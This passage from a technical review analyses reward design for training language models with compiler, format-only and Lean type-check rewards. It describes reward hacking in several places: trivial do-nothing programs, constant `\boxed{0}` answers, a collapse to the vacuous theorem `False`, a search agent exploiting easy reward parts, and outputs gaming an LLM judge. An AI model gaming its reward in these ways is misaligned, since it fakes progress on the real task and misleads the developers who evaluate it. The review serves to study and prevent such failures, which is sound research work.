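However, the lower steps teach the model to avoid errors, which it can do by writing programs that do nothing. Suppose a real attempt fails to compile 10% of the time, crashes 20% of the time, and otherwise passes either all the tests or none. If its overall probability of passing them all is s, its expected reward is −0.43 + 1.3s. A program that runs and does nothing always earns −0.3, so the real attempt earns more only if s is above 10%. On problems as hard as those in APPS were for CodeT5, doing nothing would earn a higher reward.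 If the only reward were for passing every test, a real attempt would earn more whenever it had any chance of success.

Developers have changed the reward steps in different ways. *MA-RLHF* (2024) keeps the two penalties for compile errors and crashes but raises the reward smoothly from −0.3 to +1 as the share of tests passed increases. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives 0.2 for code that parses, 0.4 for code that runs and 0.6 for code that prints anything, plus up to 0.4 for passing tests. *SecureCodeRL* adopted these steps after finding that many failed programs crashed or printed nothing.

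| Outcome | Four-step reward | *MA-RLHF* | *SecureCodeRL* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not compile or parse | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Crashes | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Runs and prints something, but passes no tests | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| Passes half the tests | −0.3 | 0.35 | 0.8 |
| Passes all the tests | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Success rate at which the attempt above beats a trivial program | 10% | 10% | 35% |

Under *SecureCodeRL*'s scheme, a program that prints a single zero gets 60% of the maximum reward for function. The attempt in the example would need to succeed 35% of the time to earn more on average. *MA-RLHF*'s version has the same threshold as the four-step reward in this all-or-nothing example, but it favours real attempts more when they often pass some of the tests.

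A very large penalty for compile errors can give a real attempt a lower expected reward than a program that compiles but passes no tests. *Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis* (2023) gives −10 for code that doesn't compile and otherwise a reward that grows with the share of tests passed, from 0 up to a maximum that the developer sets. If that maximum is 1, an attempt with a 10% risk of a compile error has an expected reward of at most −0.1, even if it passes every test whenever it compiles.

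Under GRPO, the lower steps of a reward can still affect training when they are small, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose three programs in a group of eight fail to compile, three crash and two run but give wrong answers. Their four-step rewards are all negative, but after this normalization the programs that fail to compile score about −1.2, those that crash +0.3 and the two that run +1.4. Dividing all the gaps between steps by ten would leave these scores unchanged. When no answer passes, the update therefore pushes the model towards wrong programs that run, however little partial credit they get.

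These calculations show what the rewards favour, but a KL penalty or a high success rate can keep the model from reaching it. Dou and colleagues trained a 6.7-billion-parameter model with the four-step reward and a KL penalty, and reported clearly better code generation. *CodeRL* (2022), an earlier system that used the same steps, sampled 200 programs for each APPS test problem and sorted them by outcome. After training, more programs passed the tests and fewer had compile errors, but more crashed. Some of the additional crashes probably came from programs that would previously have failed to compile.

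### Compiler feedback as one signal among several

More recent systems often add signals that a trivial program can't satisfy. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDecompiler*, train models to recover C source code from compiled programs. Their reward gives the four steps a weight of 1.0 and adds three other parts:

- +1 or −1 for whether the output is a complete C function, with a weight of 0.5
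- the share of the original code's syntax tree that the output reproduces, with a weight of 0.3
- the share of the original's data flow that it reproduces, meaning which variables get their values from which others, with a weight of 0.2

An empty C function that runs but fails the tests earns about 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. A serious attempt that crashes but reproduces 80% of the original's structure and data flow earns 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.3. The four steps alone would have given the serious attempt −0.1 and ranked it below the empty function. The similarity scores correct this, but they require the original source code, which Liu and colleagues have because their training programs come from known source. A developer who turned to a compiler because no reference answers exist cannot compute these scores.

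The check on form seems to have helped here. For the smallest model, removing it lowered the share of decompiled functions that passed their tests from 73.19% to 62.09%. Removing the compile-and-test steps instead lowered the share to 61.80%. These figures probably overstate what each part contributes. Liu and colleagues removed five parts one at a time, and the losses add up to 55 percentage points, so the parts can't be acting independently. They also chose the weights of the full reward using the same model and benchmark, which gives the full version an advantage.

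Even with all these signals, much of the code that compiled was wrong. When the smallest model worked directly from machine instructions on MBPP, another programming benchmark, 82.47% of its outputs compiled, but only 53.93% behaved like the original program.

### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

Partial credit distorts the goal because a program that stops at a lower step keeps what it has earned. Potential-based shaping is a way to reward progress without this problem. The developer gives every state of the work a number, its potential Φ, and each step from a state s to a state s′ adds a bonus of

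γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 1, the bonuses over a whole attempt add up to the final potential minus the starting one, because everything in between cancels. All attempts at a task start from the same state. If the developer also sets the potential to zero once an attempt is over, every attempt receives the same total bonus, and only the reward for the task itself determines which behaviour is best.

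Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback*, applies this idea to coding agents, which edit a program over many steps. Each error that a compiler or a code editor's analysis tool reports lowers the potential, by 0.5 in the paper's examples. The potential also includes measures of whether an edit is safe to apply and whether the agent has found the right piece of code.

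Suppose an agent starts with five errors, giving an error potential of −2.5. Repairing three of them earns a bonus of 1.5, less than the 2.5 earned by deleting all the faulty code. Setting the potential to zero at the end of the attempt adds 1.0 for the agent that left two errors and nothing for the one that deleted the code. Both bonuses then total 2.5, so the agent that did more of the actual task earns the higher overall reward.

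The guarantee covers the best possible behaviour, and a training run may stop well short of that. Shaping also won't prevent the deletion if the task reward relies on weak tests that accept the program with the deleted code. Zhang adds a penalty for failed tool operations that is not potential-based, and notes that this penalty may change which behaviour is best. The paper works out the reward on examples but doesn't train a model with it.

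Shaping also can't replace partial credit when a model writes one program and stops. It moves reward between steps without changing the totals. Standard GRPO scores each answer by its total reward, so the shaping bonus is the same for every answer in a group and disappears when GRPO subtracts the average. To benefit from shaping, a developer needs a training method that gives credit to individual steps.

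### Filtering the training data once

A developer can avoid many of these incentives by using the compiler only to filter existing code before training, not as a reward. The best direct evidence comes from Fujii and colleagues, whose syntax filter removed 9.7% of a large collection of Python files. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with and without the filter and tested it after every 10 billion tokens. HumanEval+ has the same problems as HumanEval but more tests for each.

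| Training tokens | HumanEval, unfiltered | HumanEval, filtered | HumanEval+, unfiltered | HumanEval+, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 33.7% | 36.0% | 29.9% | 30.3% |
| 20 billion | 34.3% | 35.9% | 28.9% | 29.7% |
| 30 billion | 34.0% | 37.0% | 29.5% | 31.2% |
| 40 billion | 36.6% | 37.2% | 30.8% | 30.7% |
| 50 billion | 36.9% | 37.9% | 31.4% | 31.1% |

Fujii and colleagues conclude that the filter improves scores on both HumanEval and HumanEval+. That holds for the first three rows, but by the end the gain on HumanEval was one point, less than two of its 164 problems, and the HumanEval+ score was slightly lower than without the filter. One would expect a small effect, because code made up only 16% of the training text, so the filter replaced less than 2% of the total.

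The filter therefore has much smaller benefits and risks than a compile reward. Korbak and colleagues' base model was trained only on functions that compile, yet 44% of the functions it generated failed to compile. Rewards raised compile rates above 90% in several of these experiments, but they also created an incentive to produce whatever compiles most easily, which a filter run once on human-written files does not do.

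Fujii and colleagues found some human-written Python files that were mostly comments, with little working code. A file containing only comments compiles, so the syntax filter keeps it. They dealt with these files in the next stage, which scored each file with a style checker and lowered the score in proportion to its comments. That stage added a little over one point. The larger gains came from having a language model rewrite the remaining code. Rewriting it for style added 7 to 9 points, and then making each file self-contained and more efficient added another 5 to 6.

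## Experiments that reward an answer only for its format

Most of the code experiments showed that more programs compiled but did not show that more were correct. Correctness is easy to measure on mathematics problems with known answers, where rewarding format alone has raised some test scores by about 30 points.

A format-only reward is 1 if software can extract a final answer from the model's output and 0 if it can't, regardless of whether the answer is correct. The prompt usually includes an instruction to put the final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a box, and the software extracts whatever is inside. If the correct answer is 7, an output ending in `\boxed{12}` gets a reward of 1, while one ending in "so the answer is 7" gets 0.

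### How much accuracy the reward adds

In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a slightly stricter version that also requires the box to contain valid mathematics, so `\boxed{x +* 2}` earns nothing. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's specialized mathematics model, on 17,000 competition problems. One copy received the format reward and another a reward for correct answers.

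For about 15 updates, the two copies improved together. Xin and colleagues attribute about 85% of the overall improvement to this early phase, in which the model mainly learns to present its answers. The format-only copy's performance then stayed nearly flat through step 100.

The average score of the copy rewarded only for format rose from 36.6% to 51.6% on three tests, close to the 53.0% of the copy rewarded for correctness. It trailed by ten problems on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and by two on a set of 83 problems from the AMC competition. The two copies tied on the 2024 AIME.

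The format reward also worked on other models, though not equally well. The last column below shows the gain from the format reward divided by the gain from the correctness reward.

| Model | Before training | Format reward | Correctness reward | Format gain as a share of correctness gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1% | 41.0% | 43.1% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6% | 51.6% | 53.0% | 91% |
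| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2% | 62.6% | 64.5% | 77% |
| OctoThinker-8B (based on Llama 3.1) | 18.7% | 30.4% | 38.7% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3% | 13.2% | 13.1% | 101% |
| Mathstral-7B (based on Mistral) | 23.6% | 27.7% | 32.9% | 44% |

The extreme case is DeepSeek-Math-7B, which scored 1.0% on MATH500 before training and 27.4% after format-only training. A model built for mathematics that starts with such a low score is probably failing more often to present its answers than to find them.

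Xin and colleagues then added a length reward, which peaks when a response uses half the space available. The 7-billion-parameter model's average rose to 56.8%, higher than with the correctness reward, although neither the format reward nor the length reward depends on whether the answer is right.

The other main experiment began as a control. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B repeatedly on a single problem roughly doubled its MATH500 score. They also trained it with a format-only reward to find out whether it was only learning to format its answers. The table gives their results with a training set of 1,209 problems. Brackets show the share of outputs that contained a box.

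| Test | Before training | Format reward | Correctness reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 36.0% (60%) | 65.0% (94%) | 73.6% (100%) |
| AMC 2023 | 28.1% (83%) | 45.9% (94%) | 50.6% (100%) |
| Minerva Math | 8.1% (59%) | 17.6% (89%) | 32.4% (99%) |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7% (75%) | 8.3% (83%) | 17.1% (99%) |
| AIME 2025 | 4.6% (81%) | 5.4% (90%) | 8.3% (100%) |
| Average of six tests | 17.6% (72%) | 28.7% (91%) | 35.9% (99%) |

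The format reward added 29 points on MATH500 and 11 on average, while the correctness reward added 38 and 18. The difference was largest on the harder tests. On Minerva Math, a set of undergraduate science problems, format accounted for only about two fifths of the gain.

Boxing alone doesn't explain why the two rewards led to different scores. When Wang and colleagues trained on the single problem, both rewards produced boxed answers in a similar share of outputs, but the model trained with the correctness reward still scored 7.4 points higher on MATH500. All these scores come from the checkpoint with the best average on the same tests, which somewhat inflates the scores of every trained model.

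### Outputs with no readable answer

The simplest explanation for the gain is that the models had been losing marks because the scoring software could not extract an answer from some of their outputs. Data from Xin and colleagues allow a rough test. When they sampled from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with some randomness, 87.3% of its MATH500 outputs had the right format and 61.7% were correct. If every correct output was also well formatted, then 61.7/87.3, or 70.7%, of the well-formatted outputs were correct, and that is the highest accuracy a single step of filtering for format could produce.

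The model trained with the format reward scored 70.1%. Another copy, repeatedly fine-tuned on only its own correctly formatted outputs, scored 71.3%. Both scores are about what one would expect if training did little more than remove unreadable outputs. That expected score is probably a little high, since a model is more likely to produce an unreadable output on a hard problem, where a readable one would often be wrong too. The model trained with the correctness reward scored 74.0%.

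The gain looked much larger when the models always chose the most likely next token, as in the main results. With this method, format-only training raised the MATH500 score by 22 points instead of 8, mostly because the untrained model scored only 50.8%. It probably scored so low because this way of generating text can trap a model in a loop. Wang and colleagues found repetition at the end of about 40% of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's outputs on MATH500 and about 20% of the 7-billion-parameter model's, but only about 2% of those from Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. A model stuck in a loop may never reach its final answer, so rewarding a readable answer also trains it to finish.

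They also checked whether correct answers were going uncounted because they were outside the box. A second language model judged whether each output contained the correct answer anywhere. By this measure, the untrained model's accuracy was 35.8%, almost the same as the 36.0% from the scoring software, so few of the outputs without boxes contained a correct answer.

Correct answers on multiple-choice tests sometimes go uncounted because of their format. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) took models that other groups had trained on mathematics with a reward for correct answers and tested them on general knowledge and science. When asked about a runner's average speed, Qwen2.5-7B ended its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" before this training and put the letter B in a box after it. Scoring software that reads only boxes marked the first response wrong and the second right.

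Lyu rescored the same outputs with software that accepts an answer in either place. For four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, the average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0, so 82% of the gain was a change of format. When language models judged the outputs instead of the software, the share was 77%. On ordinary mathematics problems, however, both the trained and untrained models boxed nearly all the answers that the software could read, and the format effect almost disappeared. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding on MATH500.

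Xin and colleagues' format-only model, trained only on mathematics, also improved from 36.2% to 42.7% on average across four tests of programming and science, while the model rewarded for correctness reached 37.8%. Lyu's result casts doubt on this finding, because some of the improvement may again come from where the model wrote its answers.

### Skills the model already had

A format reward contains no information about how to solve a problem, so any new correct answers must come from abilities the model already has. Xin and colleagues gave each model 64 attempts at every MATH500 problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. The untrained model and the format-only model both solved 94.0%. Training made correct answers more frequent but did not increase the number of problems the model could solve.

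Prompts alone can produce gains of similar size. When Wang and colleagues put one worked problem before each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 rose from 51.0% to 75.4% without any training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post on related experiments, reports a gain of 19.4 points for the same model from a prompt unrelated to the task. The low starting scores therefore partly reflect how the researchers asked the questions. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argued that some of the gains reported in seven reinforcement learning papers came from underestimating the untrained models.

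*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) identified one of the abilities involved, which is reasoning in code. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65.0% of its answers to MATH500, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of its answers in ordinary prose.

Shao and colleagues rewarded a model for any output with a non-empty box. After 150 steps, the model used code in 93% of its answers, and its accuracy had risen from 49.4% to 71.4%, a gain of 110 problems. The 152 problems on which it had switched from prose to code accounted for 83 of the 110. When the reward also required outputs to avoid the word "python", the gain disappeared.

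That is good evidence that the format reward worked by encouraging code, at least for this model. It doesn't rule out the simpler explanation about unreadable answers, because an answer that works through code may also be less likely to end in a loop. Shao and colleagues give code as one example of a useful habit and writing without repetition as another.

The same reward did little for most models outside the Qwen family. When Shao and colleagues used it to train several Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 models, accuracy stayed flat or fell. One OLMo 2 model used code in 98.0% of its answers but was right more often when it didn't. The format reward alone made this model worse, and adding the ban on "python" improved its result by 8.9 points.

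Xin and colleagues did find a gain for OctoThinker, which is also a Llama model, but its developers had trained it further on mathematics, so it had more ability for the reward to bring out. Xin and colleagues expect little benefit for a base model that is weak at the task.

### Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers

*Spurious Rewards* is better known for two other rewards, which people sometimes group with the format reward. The random reward gives each output 0 or 1 by chance. The incorrect-answer reward gives 1 only to outputs that match a wrong answer, chosen because it was the model's most common answer. After 300 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH500 with the random reward and 24.1 with the incorrect-answer reward, compared with 13.8 with the format reward and 29.1 with a reward for correct answers.

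Only the format reward tests something the task requires. Random rewards contain no information about the output, so their effect must come from the training method. Shao and colleagues trace it to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one batch of outputs can change a token's probability. Clipping tends to reinforce tokens to which the model already assigns very high probability, which for this model include the start of a Python program. When the researchers turned clipping off, random rewards no longer produced a steady gain, and performance rose or fell by chance from run to run.

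Format rewards don't depend on this clipping effect. Xin and colleagues made only one update per batch, so in theory clipping never applied. They also ran their combined reward for format and length with clipping switched off, and its average was still 55.0%.

The incorrect-answer reward lies in between. Shao and colleagues suggest that it may partly act as a format reward, because an output must contain a readable answer to match anything. Many of the wrong answers were also close to the right ones, so the reward may have reinforced reasoning that was mostly sound.

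*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applied random rewards to OLMo 2 at different stages of its original training. It proposes that such rewards help only if the starting model can already produce useful work from the information in the prompt. This agrees with the evidence about existing skills, but the experiment did not test a format reward.

### Were the test problems in the training data?

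Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that the models had already seen the tests. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of the text of each MATH500 problem. It completed the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and gave the correct answer for 53.6%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a test released after both models, neither model completed any problem word for word.

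The MATH500 problems were therefore very likely in Qwen's training data. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's technical report acknowledges possible contamination from the MATH dataset. This leaves open whether contamination also explains the effect of spurious rewards.

To test this, Wu and colleagues trained on randomly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved performance. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains at best, and rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones quickly ruined performance. They conclude that spurious rewards on MATH500 mainly help Qwen retrieve memorized answers.

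This is strong evidence about random rewards, but the experiment did not include a format-only reward. Wu and colleagues attribute some of the small gains on the easier arithmetic problems to learning the format. They also found that Qwen's base models scored much worse on MATH500 with the official chat template, the fixed wrapper that marks the user's question and the model's turn. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain from reinforcement learning only brought it back to its score without the template.

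Xin and colleagues did test format-only training on problems that Qwen was unlikely to have seen:

| Test | Before training | Format reward | Correctness reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 3.3% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Minerva Math | 7.4% | 16.2% | 17.3% |
| LiveMathBench | 5.0% | 11.0% | 15.0% |
| Average | 5.2% | 14.6% | 16.3% |

The AIME result is four more correct answers out of 30, and in Shao and colleagues' runs, no reward except the one for correct answers raised the AIME 2025 score by more than 4.5 points. Minerva Math gives firmer evidence. It has 272 problems, and when Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each problem's text, it completed the rest for only 0.37% of them. Format-only training still roughly doubled the score, both for this model and for the smaller one in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

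Contamination therefore can't explain the whole effect of a format reward. It may well explain why the gains on MATH500 are so large, since a model that has memorized an answer only needs to write it in the place the software checks. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) studies this mechanism inside Qwen2.5 and describes spurious rewards, including format-only ones, as activating memorized shortcuts.

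The 2026 research mostly uses the same generation of models as earlier work, so it is unclear how much a format-only reward would help current ones. Lyu's results suggest that it may help less when a model already follows formatting instructions. In one pair of 32-billion-parameter models, the untrained model boxed its answers when asked, and almost none of the gain from training was due to format.

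### When models exploit credit for form

In theory, a model could satisfy a format-only reward by answering every problem with `\boxed{0}`, but none of these runs ended that way. The base models normally attempt a problem before they write a box, and once most outputs contain one, the reward gives little further training signal. Xin and colleagues' model reached a format score of 96.3%, and its training also included a weak KL penalty.

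Longer training with a format-only reward may undo some of the accuracy gained earlier. In *Spurious Rewards*, the model rewarded only for format scored 71.4% on MATH500 after 150 steps, but its reported gain after 300 steps implies a score of 63.2%. If both figures come from the same run, the model lost more than a third of its improvement while training on the same reward.

Rewarding length has caused a clearer failure. Xin and colleagues reproduced a reward from earlier research that gives a bonus for longer responses on top of the reward for a correct answer. The responses grew so quickly that by step 54, 52.9% of them were cut off at the length limit, and accuracy fell sharply. This is why their own length reward decreases beyond the halfway point.

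In Verma (2026), *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a search agent's reward was the sum of a score for matching the correct answer and a score for using words from the retrieved text, minus penalties for too many searches, repeated searches and malformed tool calls. By step 1,000, the agent had learned to earn the easier points. Its training score was about 0.50, but the share of its test answers that exactly matched the correct one had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%.

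The run collapsed at step 1,302. Verma suspected the length limit and doubled it, but training collapsed again at step 1,416. Only one of the reward's five parts concerned format, so this case doesn't show what a format bonus would do alone. Verma also mentions a simpler case in which the format score rose while accuracy stayed flat.

A language model judge can also reward form, even when told to check correctness. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94.26% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:" because the judge tended to accept answers that opened like reasoning. In another experiment, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly to empty outputs.

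### Adding a format bonus or making format a condition

A developer who wants answers in a particular format can add a format bonus to the correctness reward, or give the correctness reward only to outputs whose answers the software can read.

Suppose that on a hard problem, a serious attempt produces a boxed answer 60% of the time and a correct one 15% of the time. The model could instead write `\boxed{0}` immediately, which always passes the format check but is always wrong.

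| Reward | Average for a serious attempt | Average for `\boxed{0}` |
|---|---|---|
| Added: 0.5 for format, plus 1 for a correct answer | 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.15 = 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Conditional: 1 if the answer is both readable and correct | 0.15 | 0 |

With the added bonus, giving up gets more reward than trying. Answering `\boxed{0}` does better whenever the bonus times the share of serious attempts that end without a readable answer exceeds the success rate. A bonus of 0.1 would be small enough to avoid this here, since 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 is less than 0.15, but too large for a problem that the model solves only 2% of the time.

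Under GRPO, even a small format bonus can have a large effect when no answer in a group is correct, as can partial credit for code that compiles. If only correct answers can earn the bonus, every answer in such a group gets zero and the model doesn't change.

Verma's remedy reverses the condition: the agent receives credit for good behaviour only to the extent that its answer is correct. If f is the answer's score from 0 to 1 and B is the total from the other parts, the reward becomes

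f + f·σ(f)·B

where σ(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f)). Suppose B is 0.5. A completely wrong answer earned 0.5 under the old reward and now earns nothing, while a fully correct answer earns 1 + 0.73 × 0.5, or about 1.37. Partly correct answers get some of the credit, so the reward rises smoothly instead of jumping. Verma reports that the agent stopped exploiting the other parts after this change.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a separate format bonus is often unnecessary. Their correctness reward already required a readable answer, and the model trained with it boxed 99% of its answers, compared with 91% for the model rewarded only for boxing.

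Wang and colleagues also trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the correctness reward alone raised its MATH500 score from 3.2% to 57.2%. The usual argument for a format bonus is that a weak model may almost never earn the correctness reward. At a success rate of 3.2%, though, about 23% of groups of eight answers would contain at least one correct one, which was apparently enough for the model to start learning. A model that starts much lower may still need some credit for format, which the developer could remove once correct answers begin to appear.

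A conditional reward can also penalize correct answers written in an unexpected form. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit which found that 38.5% of 226,000 answers rejected by checking software were correct. Most of these mistaken rejections came from differences in language, formatting or notation. Correcting such errors during training raised the final score from 51.82 to 54.46. A developer who makes format a condition of reward therefore needs software that treats "1/2" and "0.5" as the same answer.

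## Experiments that reward formal mathematical statements for type-checking

One run in Lean trained a model on autoformalization and rewarded it only for writing statements that type-checked. The model ended up giving every problem the same useless answer, which did not happen in any of the comparable format-only runs.

Take the problem "Show that the sum of two even numbers is even." One correct translation is:

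```lean
theorem even_sum (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := by sorry
```

The brackets introduce two natural numbers and the hypotheses that both are even. The claim follows the colon, with `sorry` in place of a proof. If the model omits `(hb : Even b)`, the statement becomes false, because 2 + 1 is odd, but Lean still accepts it.

### Rewarding the type check alone

Huang and colleagues normally reward a statement only if it type-checks and a language model judges it consistent with the original problem. To test whether they needed both checks, they also trained models with each check alone. They used GRPO with groups of four answers and no KL penalty. The table gives results on ProofNet's 371 undergraduate problems, which were also in the training set.

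| Reward | Type-checks | Judged consistent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.73% | not reported | 4.04% |
| Type check only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Judge only | 0.27% | 74.66% | 0% |
| Both checks | 35.58% | 57.14% | 26.15% |

The first row is for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, whose results match the last row. The paper's caption instead names the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, which started even lower, with 2.43% of its statements type-checking.

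When rewarded only for type-checking, the model quickly learned to write the same simple statement whatever the problem. One problem asked for a proof that a holomorphic function (one with a complex derivative) is constant if its imaginary part is constant. The model answered with the theorem `False` mentioned earlier. It named the theorem `realPartConstantImpliesConstant`, which may be left over from a separate ProofNet exercise about the real part.

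The low starting pass rate probably explains why this run collapsed completely, while the models that Korbak and colleagues rewarded for code that compiled still wrote short but varied Python functions. In the earlier stub example, 60% of real attempts passed, so each round of filtering multiplied the stub's odds by 1.7. With a pass rate of 6.73%, the factor is about 15. A KL penalty might have prevented the collapse, but the run with both checks avoided it without one.

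The model trained with only the judge learned a different shortcut, which was to copy sentences from the original problem into its answer. This preserved the meaning, but the copied text wasn't Lean, and only one of the model's 371 answers type-checked. The judge accepted three quarters of these answers, despite instructions to reject statements in a "weird format".

Each check blocked the shortcut that worked on the other, and the share of answers that passed both rose from 4.04% to 26.15%. But the paper's example of typical output from this run is still badly wrong. For the same problem about the imaginary part, the model wrote a hypothesis implying that every set of complex numbers is open. A single-point set isn't open, so the hypothesis is false and the theorem is vacuous. Another hypothesis should have required a constant imaginary part, but it requires only that equal values of the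 function have equal imaginary parts, which is always true.

### How reliable the judge has to be

Huang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 as the judge during training. In their tests on ProofNet, it accepted 76.82% of the reference translations and rejected 93.53% of deliberately corrupted ones. On miniF2F, a set of mostly school and competition problems, it accepted 88.52% of the reference translations and rejected 98.57% of the corrupted ones.

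Replacing the training judge with the weaker Qwen2.5-7B made the results more like those from type-checking alone. On textbook problems outside the training set, 28.5% of statements type-checked on the first attempt, up from 18.6%, but the share of type-checking statements that were also judged consistent fell from about 52% to 41%. Qwen2.5-7B was also the judge in this evaluation, which should have favoured the model trained to satisfy it.

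Human reviewers accepted 38.8% of the type-checking statements from the model trained with both checks, while the judge, Qwen2.5-7B, accepted 50.4%. The judge's acceptance rate matches its rate on the textbook problems with 16 attempts each. If the reviewers' rate also applies to those problems, the true success rate there was about 26%, not the reported 33.6%.

Huang and colleagues see no evidence that the model had learned to exploit the judge, because the judge inflated scores just as much for RAutoformalizer, an older system that they had not trained this way. It accepted 37.4% of that system's statements, while the reviewers accepted 25.0%. This is a weak test because the judge that did the scoring, Qwen2.5-7B, was not the one that had provided the rewards, DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 gave a second model trained with both checks a lower score than Qwen2.5-7B did, which is better evidence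 against exploitation. However, under DeepSeek-V3's scoring, that model's lead over RAutoformalizer on the textbook problems also nearly disappeared, at 5.4% against 5.1%.

*ReForm* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to criticize and revise its own translations. In a single output, the model writes a statement, checks it against the problem, and rewrites it until it finds no more errors. The final statement earns a reward of 1 if it type-checks and a judge finds it consistent with the problem. Each critique earns a reward of 1 if a second judge finds it accurate.

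Giving partial credit for accurate critiques could reward a model for criticizing forever. Each round is credited with its own reward plus the rewards that follow. Ignoring discounting, the first round would be credited with 3 in an attempt with three accurate critiques and a wrong final statement, but only 2 in an attempt with one accurate critique and a correct final statement. Chen and colleagues cap the credit for any round at 1, which removes this advantage, although the reason they give is training stability. Without the cap, the model did worse on all four of their tests than it had before reinforcement learning. On PutnamBench, a set of 644 university competition problems, it scored 48.9% without the cap, 49.4% before reinforcement learning and 57.3% with the full method.

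The judge that scored the final statements was right on only 79.1% of 859 examples labelled by experts, and the best judge tested reached 85.8%. These errors were apparently not easy for the trained model to exploit. Human reviewers accepted 86.1% of its statements on miniF2F and 69.4% on ProofNet, close to the 87.7% and 65.6% accepted by the model that Chen and colleagues used for evaluation. They also found errors in 38.5% of ProofNet's human-written translations, so DeepSeek-V3 was probably right to reject some of the references in Huang and colleagues' test.

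Chen and colleagues compared several systems on the same four tests. The last column is the share that passed both checks divided by the share that type-checked.

| System | Type-checks | Type-checks and judged faithful | Faithful share of type-checking statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-V1-32B-Workbook | 68.9% | 19.5% | 28% |
| Kimina-Autoformalizer-7B | 73.9% | 33.3% | 45% |
| Goedel-Formalizer-V2-32B | 77.3% | 50.1% | 65% |
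| ReForm-32B | 87.3% | 72.7% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 48.8% | 42.4% | 87% |

Statements from GPT-5, the only general-purpose model in the table, type-checked least often, but those that did were the most likely to be faithful. A type-check rate is therefore weak evidence of which of two systems translates better.

### Choosing among samples from a fixed model

The same check can be very useful when it isn't used to train the model. In *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024) drew 50 translations of each problem, discarded those that failed to type-check, and picked one of the rest at random. They judged accuracy by hand on half of a version of ProofNet with corrected references.

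| Model | Type-checks, one sample | Correct, one sample | Type-checks, after filtering | Correct, after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 9.8% | 4.4% | 42.1% | 9.8% |
| Llemma-7B | 25.7% | 6.0% | 84.7% | 16.9% |
| Llemma-34B | 24.6% | 9.3% | 89.6% | 21.3% |
| GPT-4o | 33.3% | 25.7% | 65.6% | 43.2% |

Accuracy rose by 17.5 points for GPT-4o and more than doubled for the other three models. Poiroux and colleagues found that in the rejected statements, the models often had the right idea but made small mistakes with Lean's types or library. In an example from Huang and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote `is_open` where Mathlib uses `IsOpen`. When most failures are like this, discarding them favours samples that express the same idea with the right names.

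The filter also can't train a model to write `False`, because it selects among translations the model already produces and leaves the model unchanged.

Filtering still leaves many errors, especially with weaker models. Llemma-34B produced at least one type-checking statement for 89.6% of problems, the highest rate in the table, but a random choice among them was correct for only 21.3% of problems. With filtering, the share of its type-checking statements that were correct fell from 38% to 24%. This share also fell for the other models, probably because the filter adds problems on which few samples type-check, and those tend to be harder to translate.

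After filtering, choosing the candidate most similar to the others instead of a random one added only 1.6 points for GPT-4o but 8.2 points for Llemma-34B.

Poiroux and colleagues also tested Llemma-7B after fine-tuning it on Lean Workbook, a large set of machine-translated problems. On 619 statements from research projects, 23.06% of the fine-tuned model's outputs type-checked, compared with 5.06% for the original model with examples in the prompt. But the share that a symbolic test could prove equivalent to the reference fell from 2.78% to 1.13% (from about 17 statements to 7). These counts are small, and the two versions did about equally well when the prompt included the surrounding Lean file.

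### Repairing statements with Lean's error messages

Selection pressure can also arise without training, when a model revises a single statement until Lean accepts it. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. They counted a translation as faithful if it type-checked and two language models both graded it at least 9 out of 10.

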